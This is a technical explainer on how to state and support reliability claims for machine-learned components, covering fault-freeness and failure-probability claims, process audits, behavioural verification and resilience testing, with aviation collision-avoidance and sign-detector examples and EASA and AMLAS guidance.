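# Evidence for reliability claims about learned AI components: process audits, behavioural verification and resilience testing

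## Learned components, faults and the three kinds of evidence

A learned component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include obstacle detectors in cars, networks that advise pilots and the language models behind chat services. Engineers who build such a component into something people depend on have to say how often it will fail, and someone else, usually a regulator or customer, has to decide whether to believe them. Reliability engineering, which deals with such claims, began with hardware and later expanded to ordinary software. Most of its vocabulary applies to learned components without trouble, but the word "fault" is harder to apply.

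### A sign detector and the basic terms

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses the example of a small component that detects "No Entry" signs at airports. A forward-facing camera films the ground while the aircraft taxis. Conventional software prepares the images and passes them to a deep neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that engineers have tuned on labelled images. The network classifies each image as containing a sign or not. If at least six of twelve successive results are positive, a hand-written rule confirms a sign and the crew gets an alert. Pai counts the network and the software immediately before and after it as one component. The pilots still look out of the window, so the alert is a second line of defence.

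A *demand* is one occasion on which the component must respond. For the sign detector, it could be one image or one approach to a sign, and the acceptable failure rate depends on which is chosen. In Pai's derivation, the network may miss one image in ten, while the whole component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Both figures can hold because the component fails only when seven or more of the twelve images go wrong. If misses were independent, that would happen about 5 times in 100,000, but they are correlated because successive images show nearly the same scene. Pai acknowledges this and requires engineers to check the finished component on realistic, correlated footage.

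A *failure* occurs when the component or the product does not do what is required of it. A *fault* is a lasting property of the component that causes failures on some inputs in the intended use. For example, if the network never learned to recognise a sign with a low sun behind it, the fault is present on every flight but causes failures only when the sun is low. A component is *fault-free* if it has no fault that could cause a failure of the stated kind anywhere in the stated use. This is a stronger claim than a low failure rate and needs different support.

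How often a fault turns into failures depends on the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of demands and conditions in actual use. Combining the profile with the component's behaviour gives the *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd: the chance that the next demand drawn from the intended use ends in a failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it for the simple case of a component that always gives the same response to the same demand:

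$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{x} P_{op}(x)\, O(x, f(x))$$

Here $x$ runs over all possible demands, $P_{op}(x)$ is the probability that the next demand is $x$, $f(x)$ is the component's response, and $O$ equals 1 if that response is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable. Suppose the sign detector fails on every approach into a low sun and on no other. At an airport where such approaches make up 1% of the total, the pfd is 0.01. At one where they make up 4%, it is 0.04, with the same network and the same fault. (The international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 reserves the abbreviation for dangerous failures of a safety function. The wider sense covers whichever failures a claim names.)

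The $O$ in the formula stands for the *oracle*, the procedure for deciding whether an outcome was a failure. Zhao separates the failure from the judgement about it because an oracle can miss real failures and can classify acceptable outcomes as failures. The distinction makes no practical difference for a coin toss, but it matters more as the required service becomes harder to state, as a comparison of three products shows.

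| | Sign detector | Automated vehicle | Language-model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demand | One approach to a sign | One trip or one traffic scenario | One bounded task, such as settling a billing dispute, perhaps over several turns |
| A failure | No confirmed detection | A crash, or a human driver having to take over | A wrong answer about the bill, or a tone the customer finds unacceptable |
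| The oracle | A person's label on the footage | Reconstruction of the event and expert review | Human reviewers or a second model, both of which make mistakes |

Products that run continuously do not always divide neatly into demands, and for them engineers count failures per hour or per mile instead.

Counting faults is a poor substitute for estimating the pfd, because a team can fix many faults and barely reduce the failure rate. Zhao cites a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2.

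### Why "fault" is hard to pin down in a trained model

In hand-written software, a fault is fairly concrete. The program does something other than what the specification requires, and a programmer can usually identify the lines responsible and change them. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from French aerospace, rail and car companies, uses the dependability researcher Jean-Claude Laprie's definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of a change in a system's state that may lead to failure. Under this definition, someone has to judge what the cause was, and a trained model provides much less information for making that judgement.

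A complete specification often does not exist. Pai describes the ideal behaviour as a "true" function from inputs to correct outputs and adds that this function is usually unknown. If engineers could write it down, they would seldom need to train a model. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". They give the example of a pedestrian, which no one has defined in terms of the pixel values that make up an image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down step by step, as developers do for conventional systems.

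The gap is wider for some components than for others. Some networks in airborne collision avoidance compress decision logic that already exists in another form, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) uses one of these, PyCASX, as its test case. An engineer can compare such a network with the logic it replaces, so errors can be defined fairly exactly. No such reference exists for a pedestrian detector, let alone for a model that answers customers' letters.

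When a learned component fails, the failure cannot be traced to a faulty line of code. According to Delseny and colleagues, the behaviour of classical software is determined mainly by instructions, whereas that of a learned component is determined mainly by data. When the sign detector misses a sign against the sun, the cause may be a shortage of such images in the training set, bad labels, an unsuitable network design or a training run that ended too early. Several of these may be true at once. An engineer cannot simply find and correct one wrong number among millions. The usual remedy is more training, which changes many numbers at once and may disrupt responses that were correct before. In practice, people describe a fault in a trained model as a region of inputs on which the model goes wrong, and leave the cause open.

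The third difficulty is that nobody expects the error rate to be zero. Delseny and colleagues list three errors that come with the method itself. *Approximation error* is the distance between the target function and the closest function that the chosen type of model can represent. *Estimation error* arises because the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs. *Optimisation error* arises because the training procedure may settle on a solution that is not the best available for those data. ("Error" in this sense is a measure of distance or inaccuracy. In dependability engineering the same word means something close to a fault, and Delseny and colleagues warn their readers of the clash.)

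On a strict reading, then, almost every perception network is faulty when delivered. Pai's requirement allows for this by permitting a miss in one image out of ten. Whether those misses amount to a fault in the component depends on how they are distributed. Isolated misses do no harm because the six-of-twelve rule absorbs them, but if they cluster under a low sun, the component will fail in the same way every time those conditions return.

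### Functional insufficiency

The car industry met this problem early. Its functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. A camera system can cause an accident without any such malfunction because its perception is not good enough. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers these cases. In its terms, the weakness is a *functional insufficiency*, and the circumstance that turns it into hazardous behaviour is a *triggering condition*. In the airport example, the poor recognition of backlit signs is the insufficiency and the low sun is the trigger.

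Burton and Herd distinguish insufficiencies of specification from insufficiencies of performance. If the developers never considered signs half covered by snow, the specification is insufficient. If they required the network to detect such signs and it still misses too many after training, its performance is insufficient. The remedies differ because more training on the old requirements does not add the missing one.

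In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that the sensors had registered her and her bicycle, but the system's classification of them kept changing and resetting during the last five seconds. On that account, the problem was in how the system interpreted its sensor data, and a search for a failed part would have missed it. This kind of insufficiency is a fault in the sense defined above, because it is lasting and causes failures on some inputs in the intended use. The automotive term is a useful reminder that a system can work as built and still have such a fault.

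### The dispute over failure modes and failure rates

The aviation industry has found it harder to agree on terms. A safety analysis of an aircraft lists each part's *failure modes*, the distinct ways it can fail, and gives each hardware failure a probability. Analysts combine these probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram that traces how failures of parts lead to a failure of the whole. For software, the industry's guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on rigorous development, with more rigour where failure would do more harm.

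In 2023 two standards committees drafting guidance for machine learning in aircraft, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, could not agree whether a trained model has failure modes and failure rates. Pai (2023) raised the question that August in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, posted to the System Safety mailing list for safety engineers, and reported the same split as in the old argument over conventional software. A proposed second issue of EASA's concept paper on artificial intelligence, published that February (EASA, 2023), accepted both notions for trained models. Pai thought this contradicted the agency's position that software has neither.

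EASA's final text of March 2024 keeps both positions. It restates the common view that only hardware fails at random and that the reliability of software "is not quantified per se". But it also asks applicants to classify the learned part's failures and, where a quantitative assessment is necessary, to estimate the probability of each failure mode conservatively from the model's performance figures. In a footnote, EASA concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation. For now, it will not accept learned parts that contain items at the two highest levels of criticality.

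The first argument against failure rates is that a trained model that no longer learns is deterministic. It always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas identical valves wear out and fail at different times. The model's failures are therefore systematic, and the proper response to a systematic failure is to change the design. A rate could also mislead anyone who used it like a hardware rate and assumed that two copies of a network, like two identical valves, would seldom fail at the same moment. Both copies will miss the same sign in the same image. For this reason, EASA tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the two versions are uncorrelated.

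Pai's 2025 paper gives the best answer to the first half of that argument. The model is deterministic, but the inputs it receives in use follow a distribution, so wrong answers have a long-run frequency, which is the pfd in the formula above. Pai shows that for a yes-or-no classifier this frequency equals what machine-learning researchers call the generalisation error, the expected rate of wrong answers on new inputs. Pai enters it in the fault tree as "insufficient performance", separately from random hardware failure, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice and that the frequency may shift if the inputs drift over time. Zhao reaches the same conclusion from the tradition of software reliability. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger failures or which inputs will come next, and both uncertainties need to be expressed as probabilities.

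However, this reasoning also applies to software that isn't trained. A hand-written program is just as deterministic and also receives its inputs from a distribution, so if a trained network has a failure probability, a flight-management program has one too. Pai's charge of inconsistency against EASA is therefore right in principle, but the two kinds of software are developed differently in practice. Developers of written software try to remove every error they find, and regulators accept that a rigorous process makes the remaining errors tolerably rare, whereas developers of an image classifier plan for a remaining error rate that they can measure. This is a good reason to require a failure probability only for the classifier, but it does not show that written software lacks one. Sceptics are still right that a failure rate belongs to a component together with its operational profile. It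 is a mistake to apply a rate measured at one airport to another, or to multiply the rates of two networks as if they failed independently.

Failure modes are less contentious than failure rates. Ladkin circulated a taxonomy of machine-learning failure modes on the same mailing list in 2019, although one member replied that people also expect the sun to rise tomorrow. A handbook from the European space-standards body, ECSS (2024), includes such a taxonomy and an example table for failure mode and effects analysis, the standard exercise of listing each failure mode with its consequences.

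Ladkin's 2024 paper takes neither side on rates. Ladkin describes a trained model as an "oracular subsystem", which the rest of the system consults for answers about some domain. (This differs from the oracle in the definition of the pfd, which judges answers.) Safety assessors should ask how precise the domain is, how accurate the answers are, whether the model can justify them with a chain of reasoning, and which questions the system will actually put to the model. For a network that directly controls a vehicle, Ladkin would require accuracy on all inputs in the operating range, which rules out a tolerable rate of error. Yet Ladkin also holds that a model's accuracy is determined by experience and agreement with expert judgement, both of which are matters of degree. Ladkin calls statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial and leaves open how accuracy should translate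 into risk.

### Three questions about a learned component

Someone judging a claim about the sign detector can ask whether its makers worked carefully, whether it behaves correctly, and whether the aircraft stays safe when the detector fails. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

A *process audit* examines how carefully the developers specified the component, trained it, selected the final version, converted it for the aircraft's computer and controlled later changes. The auditor looks for a disciplined process, which EASA calls learning assurance. An audit can't produce a pfd by itself, but it might reveal that images from the test set had slipped into the training set, which would undermine every accuracy figure the developers had reported.

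*Behavioural verification* examines what the component does with its inputs. It includes testing and mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in some range. The tester chooses a *targeted test* because it is likely to reveal a failure, such as a sign seen against the sun. *Representative tests* are used to estimate the pfd, so the tester draws them from the operational profile or reweights them to match it. Zhao compares targeted tests to driving lessons, in which the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and representative tests to the driving examination, which is meant to resemble ordinary traffic. A hundred failures in targeted tests may be little guide to the pfd, because the tester chose inputs that were likely to cause failures.

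*Resilience testing* examines the whole product. The tester makes the component fail or degrades its inputs, for example by dirtying the lens or suppressing detections, and observes whether the crew and the other systems keep the aircraft safe. A useful measure is *safeguard coverage*, the share of component failures that the rest of the product detects and handles. The Tempe accident is also relevant to resilience, because the automatic braking installed by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, had been disabled in favour of Uber's system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

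Certification specialists have long drawn a related distinction between process-based and property-based certification. Under *process-based* certification, an authority approves a product because its developers carried out prescribed activities. Aviation treats ordinary software this way. Under *property-based* certification, developers must show that the finished product has certain properties, however they built it. The Overarching Properties approach, which NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration have explored since the late 2010s, is property-based. Applicants argue that the stated requirements capture what people want, that the product meets them, and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. Process audits supply the evidence for the older, process-based scheme. Behavioural verification supplies evidence of the component's properties, and resilience testing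 supplies evidence of the properties of the product around it.

Neither scheme fits learned components well. Aviation's process standards call for documents and approvals in a fixed order, but developers of trained models move repeatedly between data, training and evaluation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a recurring obstacle. Property-based approval faces the semantic gap at its first step, when the applicant has to state what the component should do. The same paper cites a systematic review of certification methods for safety-critical machine learning, which found none that suffices at every level of criticality, because formal proof, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the architecture each meet only some of the objectives.

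## Stating a reliability claim that evidence can support or refute

An audit, a proof or a test can count for or against a component only once its makers have stated what they claim about it. "The sign detector is 99% reliable" is too vague, because the figure could refer to images or to whole approaches, at one airport or at all of them, and the claim includes no level of confidence. More precise claims about a learned component take three forms.

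A *fault-freeness claim* is that the component has no faults that could cause the stated failures in the stated use. Nobody can know this for certain, so the assessor gives a degree of belief in it, called the probability of fault-freeness. A *failure-probability claim* puts an upper bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and gives the confidence in that bound, for example 95% confidence that the detector fails to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. A *resilience claim* is about the whole product, for example that if the detector misses a sign, the crew still keeps the aircraft out of the forbidden taxiway, either always or in a stated share of cases.

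If the detector misses one sign under a low sun, the fault-freeness claim is refuted. The failure-probability claim still holds if such misses are rare enough, and if the pilots saw the sign in time, the event supports the resilience claim. The claims also depend on one another. Zhao points out that developers have to justify a component's reliability requirement by the needs of the whole system, considering safeguards, recovery and dependencies between components. A detector that backs up two attentive pilots can have a looser bound on its failure probability than one that steers the aircraft.

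### The perfectionist and the statistical position

The split between the first two forms is older than machine learning. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) described two extreme positions in the debate over critical software. Those who take the "perfectionist" position want convincing signs that the software has no defects, based on good development practice, document reviews, inspections, systematic testing and formal proof. Those who take the "statistical" position want to see the software run under realistic conditions and infer a failure rate from the failures they observe or from the absence of failures.

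No one can demonstrate with certainty that a program is perfect. Bugs have been found in programs even after very rigorous checking, and a correct proof applies to an abstract description of the program, not to the computer that runs it. A statistical reliability claim depends on the test conditions matching those of actual use, which is hard to judge.

Evidence for one kind of claim does not easily support the other. An assessor may be convinced that a careful process leaves few defects without knowing how often the remaining ones cause failures. Nor can an assessor tell from a thousand tests without a failure whether the pfd is zero or one in a million. Bertolino and Strigini therefore called it unjustifiable to argue that following the practices prescribed for a given safety level achieves the failure rate attached to that level. In their experience, the people who build or approve life-critical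 software instead see an extra verification step as raising the chance that no dangerous defect is left.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) turns this attitude into a theory of how software certification works. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets 71 objectives for software at Level A, the most critical, and 26 for software at Level D. Most of the work is examining requirements, specifications and code without running the software, and nobody expects to find faults that late. According to the theory, the additional objectives at Level A give more confidence that the software is free of faults, and the low failure probability follows from that confidence.

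### Why belief in fault-freeness sets a floor under survival

The two kinds of claim meet in the question that matters most to a safety assessor, which is whether the product will get through its whole service life without a failure. Let $P_{ff}$ be the probability of fault-freeness. A fault-free component survives any number of demands, while a faulty one may or may not. Adding the two cases gives

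$$P(\text{no failure in } n) = P_{ff} + (1 - P_{ff})\,P(\text{no failure in } n \mid \text{faulty}) \;\ge\; P_{ff}$$

The second term can't be negative, so the chance of survival is at least $P_{ff}$ for any number of demands. This bound holds without assuming an operational profile or independent demands. If the demands are independent and a faulty component has a pfd of $q$, the last factor becomes $(1-q)^n$. This factor shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the chance of survival falls towards $P_{ff}$.

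Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a service life of 10,000 independent demands. To be 90% sure of no failure from a failure rate alone, the assessor needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.00001, because $0.99999^{10{,}000}$ is roughly 0.905. Being 90% confident that the software is fault-free gives at least the same assurance. The rate-based figure also assumes that the assessor knows the pfd. If the assessor is only 95% confident that the pfd is that low, the guaranteed chance of survival drops to $0.95 \times 0.905$, or about 86%.

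The gap between the two routes widens as service life increases. Bertolino and Strigini's examples are a reactor protection system that has to act twice a year, a flight-critical system on a fleet of 400 airliners and a critical system in a million cars. The same arithmetic gives the probability of failure on demand (pfd) that each would need.

| Product | Demands over its life | pfd needed for 90% survival |
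|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Strigini and Povyakalo's example | 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Flight-critical system, one airliner type | 3.6 million | about 3 in 100 million |
| Critical system, one car model | 3 billion | about 4 in 100 billion |

In every row, a 90% belief that the system is fault-free would be enough in place of the figure. Testers can realistically demonstrate the figure for the reactor, but they could not run enough tests before launch to demonstrate the figure for the car.

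Strigini and Povyakalo add that a claim of fault-freeness carries over to any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses, because it does not depend on how often each demand occurs. A pfd does depend on those frequencies, as the sign detector's did on the share of approaches into a low sun. This advantage would help suppliers who develop a part before they know which car it will go into, a practice that ISO 26262 calls a "safety element out of context". The claim does not cover demands outside the original range, so a detector that is fault-free on dry taxiways may not be fault-free at an airport with snow.

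Finding a sound basis for a figure like 90% is much harder. Bertolino and Strigini wanted statistics on how many similar products from the same developer had proved free of defects, or on how often a verification method had missed defects, and noted that nobody was collecting them. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever suffer a failure of the relevant kind. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that even a perfect record can't distinguish systems without design faults from systems whose faults cause only extremely rare failures.

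Few people would accept a claim of fault-freeness on its own. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software with a 90% probability of having no catastrophic fault. That may satisfy a rule that catastrophic failures are not to be expected in the life of an aircraft type, but the risk is intolerable if, in the other 10% of cases, the software has a fault that brings down one flight in a hundred. Real systems have had faults this likely to cause failure. According to Bertolino and Strigini, the first software delivered for the Space Shuttle had a bug that would cause a synchronisation error in more than one start-up in a hundred, and the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have exposed the Ariane defect. An assessor who relies on fault-freeness therefore also needs a modest claim about the probability of failure,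 in case the software does have a fault.

### When a learned component can be fault-free

Bertolino and Strigini thought a belief of 90% or more was plausible in two situations. In the first, the program is extremely simple, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and has been checked extensively. In the second, the claim covers only certain failures, which a proof or rigorous checks have excluded. Learned components are seldom simple enough for the first situation, so the main hope for them is to narrow the claim.

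It is hard to claim that many learned components have a zero probability of failure on demand (pfd), because their makers already know of errors in them, and one known error anywhere in scope refutes the claim. In Strigini and Povyakalo's analysis, tests without failures raise the probability that the pfd is zero, and a single observed failure reduces that probability to zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case predictions for such updating. Retraining does not restore the old claim, because it produces a new component about which the assessor has to form a new belief.

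Whether a known error refutes a reliability claim depends on how the claim defines failure. The airport network missed some images, so a claim that it classifies every image correctly is false. A claim that the component confirms every sign could still be true, because only a cluster of misses on one approach would refute it.

For open-ended perception tasks, no choice of definition is likely to make perfection a plausible claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, contrast a reactor protection system, which may be simple enough to be fault-free, with the software of an autonomous vehicle, which "cannot be expected to be fault-free" because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. For the vehicle, they replace perfection with an engineering goal of one fatal event in 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than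 the bound they want to demonstrate. Unlike confidence in perfection, confidence in this goal does not give a lower bound on the probability of fatality-free operation that holds over any distance. A 90% belief that the goal has been met guarantees only about an 81% chance of a billion independent miles without a fatality, and the guaranteed chance keeps falling as the distance increases.

A fault-freeness claim is easier to defend for a network that imitates existing logic, as some networks for airborne collision avoidance do. The original logic of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, is a set of large tables that list an advisory for each combination of distance, angles, speeds and time, and researchers have trained small networks to replace them. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the most widely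 used networks with the tables. The networks gave the same answer in 92% to 99% of states where the table's entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it called for a manoeuvre. An overall average would hide the lower agreement on manoeuvres, because states without conflict fill most of the table. Not every disagreement leads towards a collision, since a weak left turn may work as well as a strong one. But the networks are not fault-free if failure means any departure from the table.

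The German Aerospace Center's paper *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* makes the strict definition achievable by changing the component, which must agree with the reference table at every listed point. On simplified open-source versions of the system, the networks alone agreed at 99.65% of points for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones, leaving roughly 7,500 and 800,000 wrong answers respectively. The developers checked every point, stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong, and had the software consult this store before the network. The combination agrees at 100% of points, so it satisfies the fault-freeness claim that the networks alone do not.

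Real encounters fall between the listed points, and the software rounds each one to the nearest point. The guarantee does not cover the effect of this rounding. The claim is also only about agreement with a table, and the table can be wrong. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that earlier researchers had shown the original proposal for this family of systems to be unsafe. Where a complete table exists, a network may also be unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables into decision diagrams that reproduce every advisory exactly without a learned component.

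The claim can also be narrowed to a bounded region of inputs, over which a proof may be possible. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proves two such systems safe within limits on how sharply the aircraft accelerate and turn. The researchers found those limits by relaxing them until the proof failed.

Teuber and colleagues examined a single class of dangerous failure within a bounded region. They asked whether the vertical networks' manoeuvre advisories could ever lead to a near mid-air collision that a proven control strategy would have avoided, provided the other aircraft was in level flight. The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". For the other six previous advisories, the analysis found thousands of regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the network first advises a climb and then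 reverses to a descent, and the near-collision follows six seconds later. Without the assumption of level flight, the analysis also found unsafe inputs for the two safe cases. The claim that the networks are free of this fault is therefore true only under all its conditions, including the previous advisory and level flight.

A claim can also cover errors in one direction only. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, train networks that never underestimate a known quantity such as a vehicle's braking distance. They assume that the true function $f$ never decreases when any of its inputs increases, and they build the network $g$ to have the same property. They then divide the input range into boxes and train the network until its value at the lowest corner $y$ of each box is at least the true value at the highest corner $y'$. For any input $x$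 in the box,

$$g(x) \ge g(y) \ge f(y') \ge f(x)$$

The network is still inexact, so a car that uses it will sometimes brake earlier than necessary, but the network has no dangerous faults as long as the assumption about $f$ is true. The method becomes impractical when there are many inputs and the function varies with all of them, so it will not produce a pedestrian detector.

Narrowing a claim leaves the excluded cases to be addressed separately. A proof that covers only intruders in level flight is of little use to an airline until someone shows that other intruders will not occur, that the system recognises them and hands over to something else, or that a separate claim covers them. An assessor should therefore ask what share of real demands falls within the claim and what happens to the rest.

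### A template for the claim

Most learned components will need a failure-probability claim, and Zhao gives a well-specified example. It concerns a customer-support service in which a language model reads a restricted account summary and policy documents, answers billing questions and recommends when to involve a person. Its numbers are hypothetical. Sorted into eight elements, the claim looks like this:

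| Element | Billing-dispute service |
|---|---|
| Version | One fixed configuration of model, system prompt, text-generation settings, document retrieval, filters, permissions and routing |
| Use | Customers of the billing service, with the frequencies of their disputes and the ways they word them |
| Demand | One billing-dispute conversation, ending in an answer, a handover, abandonment or a preset limit on its length |
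| Failure | Severity 3 or higher: materially incorrect advice, disclosure of private account data or a false report that the dispute is resolved |
| Oracle | A written severity scale, applied by rules or a model judge that experts have calibrated on audited cases |
| Bound | Below 2.5% of conversations |
| Confidence | 95%, one-sided |
| Validity period | Until a stated review date, or until a material change in the service, its users or the scoring |

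If any element is missing, the parties can disagree about whether the evidence refutes the claim. Without the severity threshold, a critic could count every awkward phrase as a failure. Without a definition of the demand, the operator could count each reply separately, so a conversation with nine good replies and a disastrous one would score 90%. Zhao keeps the judge's version separate from the service's because a new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same.

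The bound and the confidence are easy to confuse. The 2.5% bound means that if the service handles 10,000 disputes a month, the operator is prepared to accept up to 250 severe failures. The 95% confidence describes the assessment. If this kind of test campaign were repeated many times, it would produce an upper limit at or above the true failure probability at least 95% of the time. A 95% degree of belief is different because it also depends on what the assessor thought before the tests.

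With small changes, the template also fits the other two forms of claim. For fault-freeness, the bound is zero, the use is a range of demands without frequencies, and the confidence is the probability of fault-freeness. For resilience, the version covers the whole product, and the failure is an unacceptable outcome after the component has gone wrong. In Zhao's service, for example, the assistant has no permission to change accounts. Even if the model gets a dispute badly wrong, it can't alter a balance as long as the access controls work, and engineers can verify those controls as ordinary software.

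Zhao also considers a case where tests give an estimated failure probability of 1.8%, with a 95% upper limit of 2.9%. If the conversations were independent, 12 severe failures in 667 would produce about these figures. The estimate is below 2.5% but the upper limit is above it, so the evidence neither supports acceptance nor shows that the service has a failure probability above 2.5%. If the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, testing a little more than twice as many conversations would bring the upper limit below 2.5%.

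## Auditing how the component was developed

A process auditor works from developers' records, such as requirements, data logs, records of training runs and test reports. For conventional aviation software, DO-178C sets out which records an authority will want. For learned components, developers can use EASA's guidance on learning assurance and AMLAS, a method from the University of York. The aviation standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft.

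### What the guidance asks for

EASA uses the term *learning assurance* for the planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (do about as well on new inputs as on those used in development) and be robust (cope with noise and other disturbances). Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe learning assurance as ordinary development assurance extended to data and training.

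EASA turned the idea into numbered objectives in its 2024 concept paper. Developers have to show that their data are complete, representative, accurate, traceable to a source and properly separated. Before training, they specify how they will choose and train the model and what performance they expect. Afterwards, they document the training results, the effect of any later compression, the reproducibility of the training and the performance on test data. They also have to quantify how much worse the model may perform in use than in development.

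The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are not imminent. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The agency had proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the public comments.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the component's developers produce records and fit them into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Every claim in the argument points to a record, so an auditor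 can see which claims lose their support when a record is missing. The method is designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and it does not cover large language models.

ED-324/ARP6983, from the same joint committee that could not agree on failure rates, has not been published as of early December 2026, so nobody has to comply with it yet. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December, and the committee had earlier aimed for June. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), outlines the seventh draft, which shows the standard's likely content. The draft covers models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze, but not information security or human factors. Developers first assess the hazards of the function, and they cannot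 use the standard if the result is above Level C. The draft treats the model and its data processing as a single unit with its own requirements, data management, training and verification, after which existing software and hardware standards apply. A first ballot on the text drew about 1,800 comments.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic concern, which is that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes and data completeness, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. Advocates of process-based and property-based certification have long disagreed on this point.

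Approval under the draft would not mean that a model has no faults. In the committee's presentation, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but a qualified model may still have open problem reports, which record known defects that the developers have left in place. SAE International and EUROCAE also equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds of error.

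### The audit, step by step

The table combines the records that EASA and Paterson and colleagues expect developers to keep with signs that something is missing.

| Step | Records to ask for | Fault they could expose | How a gap shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and intended conditions | Derivation of each model target from a safety requirement; list of operating conditions | A situation the developers never asked the model to handle | A target without a derivation; a condition of use that is not on the list |
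| Data origin and labels | Sources, cleaning steps, labelling instructions, label checks, sample counts per condition | Errors in a condition with few samples or wrong labels | Empty categories; images of unknown origin; no measured rate of label errors |
| Separation of test data | Rule for dividing the data; log of each use of the test set | A weakness on new scenes, hidden by familiar ones | The same flight or street in both sets; repeated tests with changes in between |
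| Training and selection | Settings, training curves, results for all candidates, reasons for the choice | A weakness that a rejected candidate did not have | Only the winner's results survive |
| Conversion | List of changes after training; comparison of outputs before and after | Errors from compression or different hardware | Test results only for the version before conversion |
| Configuration control | Identifiers that link data, code, settings, trained model and installed file | An untested version in the product | Developers cannot match the installed file to a test report |

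**Requirements and intended conditions.** *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* treats the definitions of how and where a system will operate as central to learning assurance, and mistakes in them carry through to every later step. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a stop-sign detector for an autonomous car. They consider how many signs a careful human driver would miss, how many video frames will show each sign and how much distance the car needs to brake, then require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it. To give model developers a target in their own terms, they convert this safety requirement and two others, on false alarms and position, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. That measure combines the share of real signs found with the share of detections that are right.

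A detector that found the sign in 91% of frames and never raised a false alarm would have an average precision of about 0.91, so it would meet the model target but fail the safety requirement from which that target was derived. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to justify the threshold, and an auditor who asked for that justification would find the problem before anyone had trained a model.

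The example also lists the conditions the detector must handle: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The list omits snow, which would have to be added for a car sold in Norway.

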